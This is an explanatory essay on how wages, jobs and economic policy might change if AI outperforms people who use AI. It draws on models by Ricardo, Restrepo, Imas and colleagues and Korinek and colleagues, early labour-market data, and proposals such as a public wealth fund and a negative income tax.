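A chess player decides only the next move. The rules set the goal and the board shows everything relevant, so she has no information about the position that the program lacks. A forecaster is also given her goal, but she can gather information the AI may lack, for example by phoning someone who has just come back from the country in question. A researcher brings information and also decides what is worth finding out. The more a job depends on outside information and on choosing goals, the more ways a person can contribute after AI has become better at the central skill.

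How long people keep adding value also depends on how fast and certain the results are. A chess program can play millions of games against itself and learn from every one, and its users quickly find out that they lose more often when they overrule it. Researchers who overrule an AI assistant may wait a year to find out whether they were right to, and may never know for certain. They might therefore remain useful for longer than chess players did, but they might also keep overruling the AI long after doing so had stopped helping.

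Mathematics fits this explanation only in part. Computers can check proofs as reliably as they can check the result of a game, but Alman and Vassilevska Williams still improved on the AI's work. One reason is that mathematicians want more than correct proofs. Another may be that AI reached this level only in 2026. In chess, two amateurs could still beat Hydra eight years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov.

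This makes it hard to tell the fields where people will keep adding value from those where they just haven't stopped yet. Chess is only one example of how long people can keep adding value, and its 17 years are a poor guide to other fields because chess programs improved gradually on one narrow task. Metaculus's AI forecasters, by contrast, went from far behind the professionals to level with them in about a year. If they keep improving at close to that rate, forecasting will be the next test of whether people using AI can stay ahead of AI alone, provided someone gives the professionals the same systems they are competing against.

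## What happens to wages and work if AI surpasses assisted people

A company can have good reasons to employ someone who is worse than AI at every part of her job. Managers often hand over work they could do better themselves, because their time is worth more elsewhere. So AI that outperforms people who use AI wouldn't automatically make human work worthless. How much that work pays depends on the cost of running another copy of the AI, which the assisted-human definition leaves out.

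### Comparative advantage

The economist David Ricardo showed in 1817 that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is more productive at everything. Each should concentrate on the goods for which it gives up the least of everything else. This is the principle of comparative advantage, and it applies equally well to a lawyer and an AI. In this invented example, the lawyer's figures include all the help she gets from software, and AI alone still beats her at both halves of her job:

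| | Contracts drafted per hour | Clients interviewed per hour | Contracts given up per interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| Lawyer | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |

Suppose her firm can run only one copy of the AI and has to interview five clients an hour. Without her, the AI spends half of each hour on interviews and drafts 10 contracts in the other half. If she does the interviews, the AI drafts 20 an hour. She adds 10 contracts an hour, although the AI is twice as fast as she is at interviewing and 20 times as fast at drafting.

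Now suppose the firm can rent as many copies as it likes for $4 an hour. A copy needs half an hour for her five interviews, so the firm won't pay her more than $2 for them. Her comparative advantage is still in interviews, because an hour of her drafting is worth only 20 cents, but the price of AI determines what the interviews pay. If the legal minimum wage is above $2, no firm will hire her.

The principle therefore protects wages only while AI is scarce. If a copy of the AI cost $100 an hour, her interviews would be worth up to $50. The countries in Ricardo's example couldn't copy their workers, so labor was always scarce.

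The economist Tyler Cowen appeals to comparative advantage in Marginal Revolution's *My talk at DeepMind* (2026). He thinks many jobs will still need people and expects more leisure rather than mass unemployment, though he is unsure how long that will take and says AI has so far made him busier. The example supports his view that people will still have work, but it doesn't show that the work will pay well.

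### Wages tied to the cost of compute

In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Restrepo (2025) works out where wages would settle in the long run. He assumes that AI can eventually do every kind of work, including physical work, with a finite amount of compute, and that the supply of compute keeps growing without limit. He uses "AGI" to mean AI that can reproduce what people do, given enough compute, even if it isn't better than anyone at anything.

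He then divides work into two kinds. The economy can't keep growing without more bottleneck work, unless the price of that work rises without limit. Likely examples are producing food and energy, delivering goods and doing science. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed amount while everything else grows, and its price stays within bounds. Restrepo suggests crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics as examples.

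He proves that AI ends up doing every kind of bottleneck work, possibly alongside people, while people may keep some supplementary work to themselves. If AI did only some bottleneck jobs and people did the others, AI's part of the work would grow with compute while the human part stood still, like a law firm with millions of contracts and five interviews an hour. To keep growing, the economy has to use AI for the interviews as well. This is consistent with comparative advantage, although that theory might seem to give some bottleneck jobs to AI and the others to people. In Ricardo's theory, when one country is much larger than the other, it makes both goods and sets their relative price.

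Output then grows as fast as compute. If AI also does the research, growth is faster still:

growth of output = growth of compute × (1 + 1/β)

Here β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If β is 2 and compute grows by 20% a year, output grows by 30%. In this model, output growth explodes only if compute growth also explodes.

When AI also does a kind of work, the wage for it is the cost of the compute that would replace the worker. Suppose a translator and a plumber each earn $20 an hour. Reproducing an hour of the translator's work takes $2 of compute, while an hour of the plumber's takes $40, mostly to run a robot. The translator's wage falls to $2. The plumber's can rise as the economy grows and demand for plumbing increases, but only to $40, because customers would switch to the robot above that price. If plumbing were supplementary and only people did it, the wage would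 stay below $40. A translator who can also fix pipes would earn more by switching to plumbing, since anyone's best-paid work is the work that would take the most compute to replace.

Together the two now earn $42 an hour instead of $40. Restrepo proves that total wages never fall below their level before AGI. Workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so if they earn more by staying outside it, they can't be worse off as a group. But the theorem applies only to total wages, and the translator has lost 90% of her income.

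Total wages hold up as AI gets cheaper because cheaper AI also makes goods cheaper. If compute costs halve for every kind of work, the plumber's limit drops from $40 to $20, but the things a plumber buys also cost half as much. A worker loses when AI becomes cheaper at her job faster than at making what she buys. The theorem is weakest on this point. If data centres compete with households for land and electricity, prices for these may rise while wages fall, and people in a zone without AI would have to pay those prices too. Restrepo points out that the combined income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise, which would help workers who own land.

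Workers' share of income shrinks in any case. If wages total $40 billion and can't grow, and compute earns its owners $60 billion, workers' share is 40%. If compute and its earnings grow tenfold, the share falls to about 6%, and after another tenfold increase it is below 1%. In Restrepo's analysis, the share approaches zero as compute keeps growing.

His figures also give a rough idea of how far away this might be. He cites a 2023 estimate that all the world's computers could perform about 10²¹ operations a second, and estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ for a human brain, so computers matched only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. To match 8 billion, compute would have to grow between 80,000-fold and 8 million-fold. At the tenfold yearly growth in effective compute that Genewein and colleagues estimate, that would take five to seven years. Raw operations are a poor measure of what it takes to replace a person,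 so this calculation can't predict a date, but growth at that pace would quickly close a very large gap.

Restrepo also shows that how wages change depends on whether compute or algorithms are scarce. If compute is scarce, companies automate each task only when the worker's wage has risen to the cost of replacing the worker, so wages change smoothly. If algorithms are scarce, people who can do the last task that AI can't may earn $200 an hour because everyone needs them, then only $40 once someone finds the missing method.

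AI can limit wages without surpassing assisted people. An AI system that needs 50 attempts to match a surgeon still limits the surgeon's pay if 50 attempts cost $40. An AI system that outperforms every surgeon who uses AI, but costs $10,000 an hour, hardly limits it. The assisted-human definition matters for wages because, as long as people add something AI can't supply, better AI can make them more valuable, as better equipment does for a surgeon. In Restrepo's model, compute and human skill multiply each other's output before AGI. After AGI they only add to it, so doubling the compute doesn't raise the value of an hour of human work.

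### Competence and coordination

Restrepo's model leaves out companies, which are central to *How and when does AGI transform the economy?* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026). This essay, also titled *The Economics of Intelligence*, argues that AI will transform the economy when AI systems get good at working together. Imas, Koh and Legg, who all work at Google DeepMind, set out the mathematics in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026).

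The paper distinguishes competence, which is skill at particular tasks, from coordination, which is the ability to work well with others. Its main example is an economy of 14 people. Six coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, six writers score the reverse, and two coordinators score 1 at both but are very good at helping a team work together. A company needs both skills, so its competence is the harmonic mean of its members' average scores, which stays low if either score is low. Competence is 1.8 for a company of coders and 5 for an equal mix of coders and writers. Mixing them almost triples a coder's wage, from 1.49 to 4.13, although nobody gets better at coding. Imas and colleagues call this "mosaic intelligence". Through it, a team of people can beat AI that is better than the average person, because copies of one model all have the same weak spots.

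Coordination determines how large a company can usefully become. With m workers and average coordination c,

output per worker = competence × gain from dividing the work × (1 + m)^(c − 1)

Dividing the work helps a lot in a small company and little in a large one. If c is below 1, the last term shrinks as the company grows, because people spend more time in meetings and lose information when they hand work over. Output per worker therefore peaks at a certain size, which in this example is 1.75/(1 − c) − 1:

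| Average coordination | Best company size |
|---|---|
| 0.75 (coders and writers) | 6 |
| 0.90 | About 17 |
| 0.97 (coordinators) | About 57 |
| 0.99 | 174 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

Raising coordination from 0.75 to 0.90 adds about 11 workers, while raising it from 0.99 to 1 removes the limit. Above 1, each added worker makes all the others more productive, and a single huge company can outcompete everyone else. Imas and colleagues think AI could exceed 1 because copies of a model can pass on their complete notes and share one goal. They call AI "supercompetent" when it beats every person at every task, and "supercooperative" when its coordination exceeds 1. They reserve the term ASI for AI that meets both conditions and coordinates better than any person.

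This definition compares AI with individual people and doesn't mention their tools. The model treats a person who uses AI as a company with human and AI members, so whether AI surpasses her is a result of the model rather than part of the definition. Supercompetent AI could fail OpenAI's test, because a team of brilliant but badly coordinated copies may do better with a human coordinator. ASI would pass it, because in the 14-person example a company's abilities are averages over its members, and anyone worse than AI at everything lowers every average. That result depends on the averaging, which doesn't account for a weaker reviewer who notices mistakes the AI misses.

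AI could also exceed the coordination threshold of 1 while remaining worse than the best human coders and writers, because the threshold doesn't compare AI with people. Companies made up of such AI might still drive human companies out of business by being much larger. An economy could lose most of its human jobs to AI that isn't superintelligent by this definition.

新智元's *0裁员，专家工资先降30%！DeepMind联创推演AI第一刀* (2026), a Chinese news report on the paper, gives the wages after AI enters the 14-person economy. A copy of the AI costs 1 to run, and people who stay out of work get 0.25.

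| | Coders' and writers' wage | Coordinators' wage |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 4.15 | 2.41 |
| AI as good as the average person working alone | 2.90 | 1.30 |
| AI better than everyone at both tasks, with the same coordination as before | 0.39 | 0.48 |

In the second row, the wages of coders and writers fall by 30%, even though all 14 people still have the same kind of work and their teams are almost three times as productive as the AI. Their wages fall because the price of what they sell falls. Anyone can start a company of seven AI copies, which by the paper's formula breaks even at a price about a third lower than before, and human teams have to accept that price too. In the last row, the coordinators have the highest wage instead of the lowest, because badly coordinated AI companies can still use them.

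In his summary of the work, Imas expects AI to affect wages before it affects employment or the size and number of companies. If he is right, steady employment is poor evidence that AI isn't affecting workers. Whether jobs disappear gradually or all at once depends on which of AI's abilities improves. In one run that 新智元 describes, AI coordinates fairly well and its competence rises from 3 to 3.4, and the number of specialists in mixed companies falls gradually to zero. In another, its competence stays at 4 while its coordination improves, and all 12 specialists lose their jobs at once.

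AI's coordination was still well below the threshold in the studies Imas and colleagues cite. Teams of AI agents failed at 41% to 87% of tasks in one set of tests, often because they lost information when handing work over. Adding agents lowered performance by 39% to 70% on plans where each step depends on the last. 新智元 reports that output grows with the number of agents raised to a power of 0.48 to 0.68. With an exponent of 0.6, ten times as many agents produce about four times as much. Some of these tests date from 2025, so current systems may do better. Imas and colleagues also describe their formula as somewhat ad hoc and present its results as scenarios, not forecasts.

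### Three scenarios to 2030

Restrepo describes an end point and gives no dates. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper that the Anthropic Institute published in September, covers the United States to 2030. Restrepo sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, so all three of these models come from people with ties to AI developers.

Korinek and colleagues divide workers into two groups. About 62% have management, professional, sales and office jobs, which they call cognitive occupations and which AI can affect directly. The model leaves out advances in robotics, so AI can't do the work of the other 38%, such as electricians and builders. Displaced office workers look for jobs in both groups but have trouble switching from one to the other.

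Each scenario combines assumptions about how much work AI can do, how widely companies use it and how often it replaces people instead of helping them. In the extreme scenario, AI can do half of all tasks by 2030 and companies use it for 60% of those, or 30% of the economy's work. Where it is used, AI more than doubles productivity, does 90% of the tasks without a person and creates no new tasks for people.

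| In 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work that involves AI | – | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | – | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive occupations | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
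| Wage in other occupations | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | – | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, workers as a group get 45% of an economy that is 32% larger than it would be without AI. That equals about 60% of the economy without AI (0.45 × 1.32 ≈ 0.60), which is what they would have received anyway, so nearly all of the gain goes to the owners of capital. Cognitive workers lose heavily, with their unemployment rate reaching 17.9% and their total pay falling by 31%.

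The electricians earn a third more because they are scarce. Offices can produce far more than before, but buildings still need wiring, and there are hardly any more people to do it. Bottleneck work pays more in this way until AI can do it. Capable robots would put the electricians at a disadvantage, because they would then be competing with both the robots and the former office workers.

This also explains why a larger supply of AI can raise average pay here, although it lowered the lawyer's pay in the earlier example. Cheaper AI hurts the people it can replace and helps those it can't. If companies can add computers and other capital without limit, the average wage in the extreme scenario is 30% higher than without AI. If capital is slow to build, the average wage is 9% lower, because more of the gain goes to people who already own capital.

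Whether cognitive workers lose pay or jobs depends on how fast wages adjust. With fully flexible wages, their pay falls by 42% in the extreme scenario, but only 2.6% of them are unemployed. With very rigid wages, their pay is 2.8% higher than without AI, but 24% are unemployed. An economist who looks at only one of these measures could miss a major upheaval.

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. The economist Peter McCrory, who co-wrote the paper, stresses in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) that the scenarios aren't predetermined. In August 2026 the researchers asked 10,980 American adults what they expected AI to be able to do and how companies would use it. The median answers produced results close to the substantial scenario.

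Even in the extreme scenario, AI is far from surpassing assisted people at everything. It handles just under half of today's cognitive work, and workers still get 45% of national income. Labour's share of income can fall by a quarter while people remain indispensable to most of the economy. The model also omits several things that could make the outcome worse, such as unemployed people spending less and so putting others out of work.

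### Wages and jobs so far

All three scenarios start from the same measurements, which show little use of AI so far. In mid-2026, AI could help with about 14% of the work in the American economy, and Korinek and colleagues estimate that people used it for about a tenth of that. This comes to 1.4% of all work, which fits their description of the effects on the labour market as muted. But use is spreading. Census Bureau surveys found that 18% of American firms used AI in late 2025, and Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) puts the share at a quarter.

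Overall employment looks healthy. The share of Americans of prime working age who have a job was near its all-time high in 2026, according to *What remains scarce after AGI?*, a summary of an interview with Imas and the economist Phil Trammell. The clearest signs of trouble are among people starting their careers. Anthropic (2026) reports weaker employment growth in recent years for entry-level workers in the American occupations most exposed to AI. 新智元 reports that entry-level employment in exposed occupations fell by 7.7% to 19% and starting pay fell by 4.2%, while the jobs and pay of senior staff held steady or rose. It adds that start-ups built around AI have 25% fewer staff than comparable companies.

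The stable position of senior staff fits the idea that AI needs people to direct it. But employment among beginners has fallen by more than their starting pay, which doesn't fit Imas's expectation that wages will move first. One possible explanation is that companies rarely cut pay and find it easier to leave a junior post empty than to offer half the salary. In the 14-person economy, wages adjust immediately, so pay falls first. Korinek and colleagues consider the evidence on starting wages mixed, and companies may have hired fewer beginners for other reasons, such as the cost of borrowing.

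These data can't yet show which scenario is under way. Almost all of the difference between the scenarios comes after 2027, and conditions in 2026 are close to what both the modest and the extreme one would produce. Early effects are most likely to appear among beginners in occupations exposed to AI, because a company can stop hiring long before it is willing to dismiss anyone.

### Checking what AI produces

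If AI does most of the work, people might make a living by checking it. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that the cost of automating work is falling faster than the cost of verifying it. The amount of AI output people can afford to check then limits growth.

For example, suppose AI writes a safety report for $1 and an engineer charges $100 to spend two hours checking it. If the AI becomes 100 times cheaper, the total cost falls from $101 to $100.01, about 1%. Nearly all the money goes to the engineer, and a company that wants ten times as many reports needs ten times as many engineer-hours. In Restrepo's terms, checking would be bottleneck work that AI can't do. Engineers' pay could then keep rising with the economy.

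But companies may not check AI's work. Suppose one report in 20 contains an error that costs the customer $3,000, or $150 per report on average. A $100 check that catches every error is then worth paying for. But if the customer bears the loss and can't tell a checked report from an unchecked one, the company saves $100 by skipping the check. Catalini and colleagues warn that unverified AI could lead to a "Hollow Economy", in which companies produce more and more that is worth less than it seems. To prevent this, they want AI whose work is easier to observe, faster ways to train experts, and systems that do less damage when they fail.

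AI can also do the checking. If it can check a report as well as the engineer does for $2 of compute, checking pays $2, like translation. In its November tests, Epoch AI found that AI judged its own work poorly, which gives the engineer some protection for now.

A person could still be useful as someone to hold responsible. An engineer who signs a report can lose her licence or go to prison over it, and a customer may insist on her signature even if her review adds nothing. This role depends on law and custom rather than skill, so it could survive AI that is better at everything. But signing takes seconds, so unless the law requires a real review, one engineer could sign thousands of reports and very few engineers would be needed.

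People learn to spot errors in contracts or code through years of writing contracts or code themselves, usually in the entry-level jobs that are now growing more slowly. A profession that stops hiring beginners today may have nobody left in 20 years who can check the AI's work. As experts became scarcer, they would cost more to hire, which would increase the incentive to let AI do the checking.

### Services people want from people

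Some customers care who does the work as well as how good it is. Imas and Trammell, who discussed this with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2026, use the term "relational sector" for work such as medicine, art and personal services, where customers pay partly for a person's involvement. A restaurant pianist, for example, already competes with flawless recordings that cost almost nothing. Being surpassed by AI doesn't matter much in such work, because a better performance by a machine is a different product.

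Restrepo doubts that the preference for human workers is as strong as people assume. He asks whether a patient would still insist on a human therapist if an AI could match the best in the world, know her perfectly, never get tired and be available at any hour. He also asks whether anyone would refuse a sick child better treatment because it lacked "the human touch". He assumes that enough extra compute can make up for the lack of that touch, so the human touch raises the limit on wages but doesn't remove it.

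Restrepo's examples are convincing for medicine, where patients mainly want to get better, but less so for work where people care who does it. Parents go to a school concert to hear their own children, so a machine's performance would not be a substitute, however much compute was available. Restrepo himself lists live performance and hospitality among the jobs that people may keep.

He expects such jobs to offer stability but no growth in pay. This follows from his assumption that AI can replace any work at some price, but that assumption fails for services that customers want only from people. Suppose national income grows tenfold, the number of people in these services stays the same, and customers keep spending 10% of their income on them. Pay in these services then also grows tenfold, and labour's share of income never falls below 10%. If customers instead spend the same amount as before,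 pay stays the same and labour's share falls to 1%. Nobody knows which is closer to how people would spend once everything else is cheap. Patel's guests also discussed whether this human economy would shrink as a share of the whole economy.

The number of jobs depends on who the customers are. In Restrepo's limit, nearly all income goes to the owners of compute, so they would decide how much live music and human care to buy. A few thousand very rich families would hire only a limited number of pianists, but if everyone owned some of the compute, millions of people could afford to hire one another.

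## How the definition of superintelligence shapes proposals for the economy

OpenAI wants every citizen to own a share of the AI economy through a public wealth fund. The fund is the best-known idea in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, the April 2026 paper that defines superintelligence by comparing AI with people assisted by AI. OpenAI's summary, *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, lists 11 ideas for the economy and nine for safety and public oversight. Most of the economic ideas would make sense even if AI never outperformed people who use it, and a few depend on those people not being outperformed.

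### From superintelligence to a new social contract

The OpenAI paper that Gardels quotes at length in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* argues that industrialisation made societies richer but also caused hardship, and that the United States responded in the Progressive Era and the New Deal with labour protections, safety standards, a social safety net and wider access to education. OpenAI thinks markets usually work well on their own, but it sees a role for industrial policy (deliberate government action to shape the economy) when a new technology creates problems that existing institutions can't handle. It expects superintelligence to be such a technology, and concludes that the response must be even more ambitious than those of the Progressive Era and the New Deal.

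This argument leaves out a step, because wages depend on what AI costs as well as on what it can do. Altman's earlier version didn't have this gap, because it was directly about wages. According to GovAI's *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI*, Altman asked in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything* what to do if advanced AI pushes the price of many kinds of labour towards zero. That leads directly to the question of how people without wages will live.

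OpenAI's position on access also fits badly with its definition. OpenAI says that some systems may need safety controls, and that people should be able to take part in the economy without the most powerful models if they have useful, affordable AI. But a bookkeeper with a cheap public model could lose to companies with a much better one, which would bring superintelligence closer by OpenAI's definition.

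### How OpenAI's main proposals would work

The public wealth fund would invest in AI companies and in the wider economy, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI leaves it to governments and AI companies to decide how to fund it. Gardels notes that Altman has elsewhere suggested an annual tax of 2.5% of the market value of companies above a certain size, payable in shares. If a company issued new shares to pay the tax and the fund never sold any, the fund would own 22% of the company after ten years and 40% after 20. According to Gardels, the richest tenth of Americans own 93% of all shares.

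OpenAI also wants to move taxes from wages to capital, because replacing workers with AI could reduce tax revenue. Fortune (2026) quotes its suggestions: higher taxes on capital gains "at the top", on corporate income or on sustained profits from AI, and perhaps "taxes related to automated labor". As a rough example, the government collects $15,300 in payroll taxes and perhaps $13,000 in income tax on an American employee's $100,000 salary. If AI replaces her for $20,000 a year, her employer's profit rises by about $88,000, and the 21% corporate tax on that is about $18,400. The government loses roughly $10,000, unless the AI developer pays more tax. Social Security and Medicare lose the whole $15,300, because they depend on payroll taxes.

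A tax on automated labour would be hard to apply, because someone has to decide when AI has replaced a worker and when it has helped one. *Token Taxes* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) instead proposes a surcharge on AI use at the point of sale. A token is a small piece of text that a model reads or writes. Developers already charge by the token, so the surcharge would be easy to calculate, but a lawyer who uses AI to write better briefs would pay the same rate as a firm that uses it to replace lawyers.

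According to The Decoder, OpenAI suggests that employers and unions run temporary trials of a 32-hour week at full pay, and make the shorter week permanent if productivity holds up. Staff would have to get 25% more done per hour to produce as much in 32 hours as in 40. AI could make that possible for a claims adjuster who still has to handle difficult cases. But if AI handles every case better without her, her employer has no reason to pay her for even 32 hours. OpenAI also wants companies to put some of what they save through AI into pensions, healthcare and childcare, and to give workers a formal say in how they introduce AI.

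OpenAI compares access to AI with literacy and electricity. It wants free or cheap access, basic training for everyone, and "startup-in-a-box" packages with small grants and model contracts for new businesses. For people who lose their jobs, it proposes more flexible unemployment benefits, fast cash payments and training vouchers. These would start automatically when indicators of disruption crossed set thresholds, and stop when conditions improved. Benefits such as health insurance would follow workers from job to job. Some displaced workers could move into childcare, elder care or teaching, and a "family benefit" would support people who look after relatives.

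### From a list of ideas to a 5% stake

By June 9, OpenAI had received more than 400 responses and was choosing recipients for research grants of up to $100,000 each. By then, the wealth fund was also attracting interest from politicians who usually disagree. President Trump said of the public and the AI companies, "You make them a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public to own half. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) reported that no legal mechanism for such a plan existed.

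A more definite offer followed in July. OpenAI proposed donating between 1% and 5% of its shares to start a fund, and had discussed the idea with White House officials for over a year, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Proposes 5% Equity Stake* (2026), citing the Financial Times, gives the figure as 5%.

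At the $850 billion valuation that Stan reports, 5% of OpenAI is worth $42.5 billion, or about $125 for each of 340 million Americans. If the fund paid out 4% a year, each person would get $5 a year. Sanders's proposed 50% stake would pay each person $50. To pay everyone $12,000 a year at the same rate, a fund would need about $102 trillion, which is 120 times OpenAI's entire value. So the proposed stake can't replace anyone's wages unless AI companies become vastly more valuable. It might still be worth having, because shares cost much less before such a rise than after it.

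Public ownership also creates a conflict of interest, because it gives the government a reason to regulate the company leniently (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*). If a safety rule lowered OpenAI's value by $100 billion, a fund that owned 5% of the company would lose $5 billion. A fund that held the whole stock market would have less at stake in any one company but would also gain less if the profits went mainly to AI developers.

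Governments can take stakes in companies and set up public funds without superintelligence. Stan notes that Trump had already taken government stakes in Intel and IBM. The OpenAI Foundation's *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* cites the funds of Norway and Alaska, which began with oil money. But governments that set up oil funds usually own the oil or have the right to tax it, whereas AI companies belong to their shareholders. A public fund that holds AI shares therefore has to buy them, obtain them by taxing the companies or receive them as donations.

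### Choosing policies without knowing which future will arrive

In *Economic Policy for AGI*, an essay for the DeepMind Institute, Jacobs and Imas (2026) assess 11 policies by how much they improve people's welfare, how much control they give people over their own lives, how feasible they are and how well they hold up across different futures. They don't try to predict how far AI will go. A Google DeepMind research paper with the same title extends the comparison to 24 policies on work, welfare and tax. The futures it considers range from a mild shock, in which people need some time to find new jobs, to a theoretical limit at which the economy no longer needs human labour. The researchers used an automated method with several agents, which can compare many policies quickly but doesn't test any of them in practice.

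The paper recommends a "least regret" strategy, one that should turn out reasonably well whichever future occurs. After a mild shock, retraining might be the best policy and a basic income large enough to live on might be wasteful, but at the limit that income might be essential and retraining nearly useless. The strategy centers on a negative income tax, supplemented by industrial policy for particular sectors.

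A negative income tax pays people who earn little, instead of taxing them. The economist Milton Friedman popularised the idea in 1962. Each person has a guaranteed minimum, and the payment shrinks as earnings rise:

payment = guarantee − rate × earnings

With an invented guarantee of $12,000 and a rate of 40%, the results are:

| Earnings | Payment | Total income |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
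| $15,000 | $6,000 | $21,000 |
| $30,000 | $0 | $30,000 |

People always gain by working more, because they keep 60 cents of each extra dollar they earn. A universal basic income of $12,000 with a 40% tax on all earnings would leave each person in the table with the same total as this plan. But the government would first have to send $12,000 to each of roughly 270 million adults, or $3.2 trillion a year, and then collect much of it back.

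The negative income tax suits an uncertain future because it responds to lost pay as well as lost jobs. Suppose a town has 100 workers who each earn $50,000, so nobody receives a payment. If AI puts 20 of them out of work, those 20 receive $12,000 each, or $240,000 a year in total. If everyone keeps their job but pay falls to $25,000, each worker receives $2,000, or $200,000 in total. Unemployment insurance would pay nothing in the second case, which matters if Imas is right that AI will affect wages before employment.

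Critics worry that such payments discourage work. Marinescu (2025), in *Resilient by Design*, replies that research usually finds limited effects, and that the concern matters less if AI makes jobs permanently scarce. If ten people are competing for one job, the job can still be filled when one of them stops looking.

Funding is a bigger problem. If all 100 workers lost their jobs, the payments would reach $1.2 million a year, and the taxes on their wages would disappear. The negative income tax only determines who receives money, so in that case it would need taxes on capital or consumption as much as a basic income would.

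*An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (2025) estimates when AI profits could pay for a universal basic income. If the government collects 15% of those profits, a basic income equal to 11% of national output becomes affordable without new taxes once AI is about five to six times as productive as existing automation, even if no new jobs appear. If the government collected about 33%, AI would need to be only half as productive. These results come from one model. Its threshold compares AI with older machines, so whether a country can afford a basic income depends on how much AI produces and how much of that the government collects, not on whether AI outperforms the smartest people.

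Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) also plans for several futures, and it recommends different measures for each:

- At around 5% unemployment, Anthropic would give more people investment accounts, support training, and top up the pay of workers who have to take worse jobs.
- At around 10%, it would extend unemployment insurance, pay for the basic needs of people who have used up their benefits, and support rules on how fast companies replace workers.
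- If unemployment passed its historical peaks, new taxes, a basic income, a sovereign wealth fund and more public jobs in areas such as care might become necessary. Anthropic doesn't yet endorse particular policies for this case.

Anthropic warns that some measures for the mild case could do harm in the extreme one. A tax credit for companies that keep their staff can help people through a bad year, but if most jobs never come back, it makes people's incomes depend more on employment just when they need to depend less on it. Governments therefore need to know which case they face, but not necessarily whether anyone has built superintelligence.

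### Resilience instead of drastic measures

Kapoor and Narayanan agree that governments should prepare for uncertainty, but they put more weight on avoiding mistakes that are hard to undo. They argue in their essay that drastic measures to control superintelligent AI would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal technology. They want governments to reduce uncertainty, for example by collecting better evidence, and to build resilience, which is the ability to absorb a shock whatever its cause. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan sums up their advice to policymakers as "Improve resilience, promote diffusion", where diffusion means the spread of AI through the economy.

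In a later essay, Kapoor objects to extraordinary government measures. According to a summary by Stephen Downes, who doesn't really agree with him, Kapoor argues that such measures tend to restrict activities because of anticipated harms, limit the freedom of people who aren't directly responsible for those harms, and bypass normal government processes.

These objections rule out few of the economic proposals. A negative income tax restricts nobody's use of AI. Anthropic's proposed rules on the pace of job cuts would restrict companies, but only after unemployment had reached about 10%, when the harm would already have happened. The rules would be more open to the second objection if they also bound companies that had dismissed nobody. Anthropic wants them to apply to every company, because a company that slowed its job cuts alone would lose business to the others. According to a review on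 Jotwell, a site where law professors review recent scholarship, Kapoor and Narayanan's argument doesn't extend to laws about harms that AI already causes, including the displacement of workers.

The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* applies the idea of resilience to jobs. A programme for young programmers won't help if AI hurts mid-career accountants instead, so the magazine recommends general protections, such as unemployment insurance, that pay whoever needs them. These protections also need repair. Anthropic says that during the pandemic, old computer systems in many states couldn't handle the number of claims, took months to deliver emergency benefits and paid out billions of dollars improperly. Fixing these systems would also be useful in an ordinary recession.

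Solon and Gramm reject even this in *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*, arguing that such safety nets have failed in the past and could leave millions of people idle. Their objection is strongest if AI creates enough good new jobs, because benefits might then keep people from taking them. If AI doesn't create enough of these jobs, people will be idle with or without benefits.

### What each proposal needs to be true

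The table sorts the main proposals by the weakest claim about AI that would justify each one. For a government, AI "beats" a worker when an employer prefers it because it is better or cheaper.

| Weakest claim needed | Proposal | If AI also beats workers who use AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI beats many unaided workers | Training in AI | Loses most of its value for earning a living |
| | Access to AI for everyone | Still useful at home, less so for earning a living |
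| | Four-day week at full pay | Employers have little reason to agree |
| | Faster unemployment benefits | Still useful, but many people use them up |
| | Negative income tax | Still works, but costs far more |
| | Small wealth fund or investment accounts | Become more valuable if profits rise |
| AI beats workers who use AI in many jobs | Taxes on capital or AI use in place of wages | Become necessary as wages shrink |
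| | Rules on how fast companies replace workers | Buy time |
| | Large public programme of care jobs | Useful while people prefer human carers |
| Human labour loses most of its value | Basic income large enough to live on | Not needed while other work pays well |
| | Wealth fund as most people's main income | Not needed while other work pays well |

Most of OpenAI's economic proposals depend only on the weakest claim, which is already true of AI at many tasks. The proposals that would amount to a new social contract depend on the strongest claim, which could be false even if AI met the assisted-human definition. For example, AI could outperform assisted people at all office work while electricians earned more than ever.

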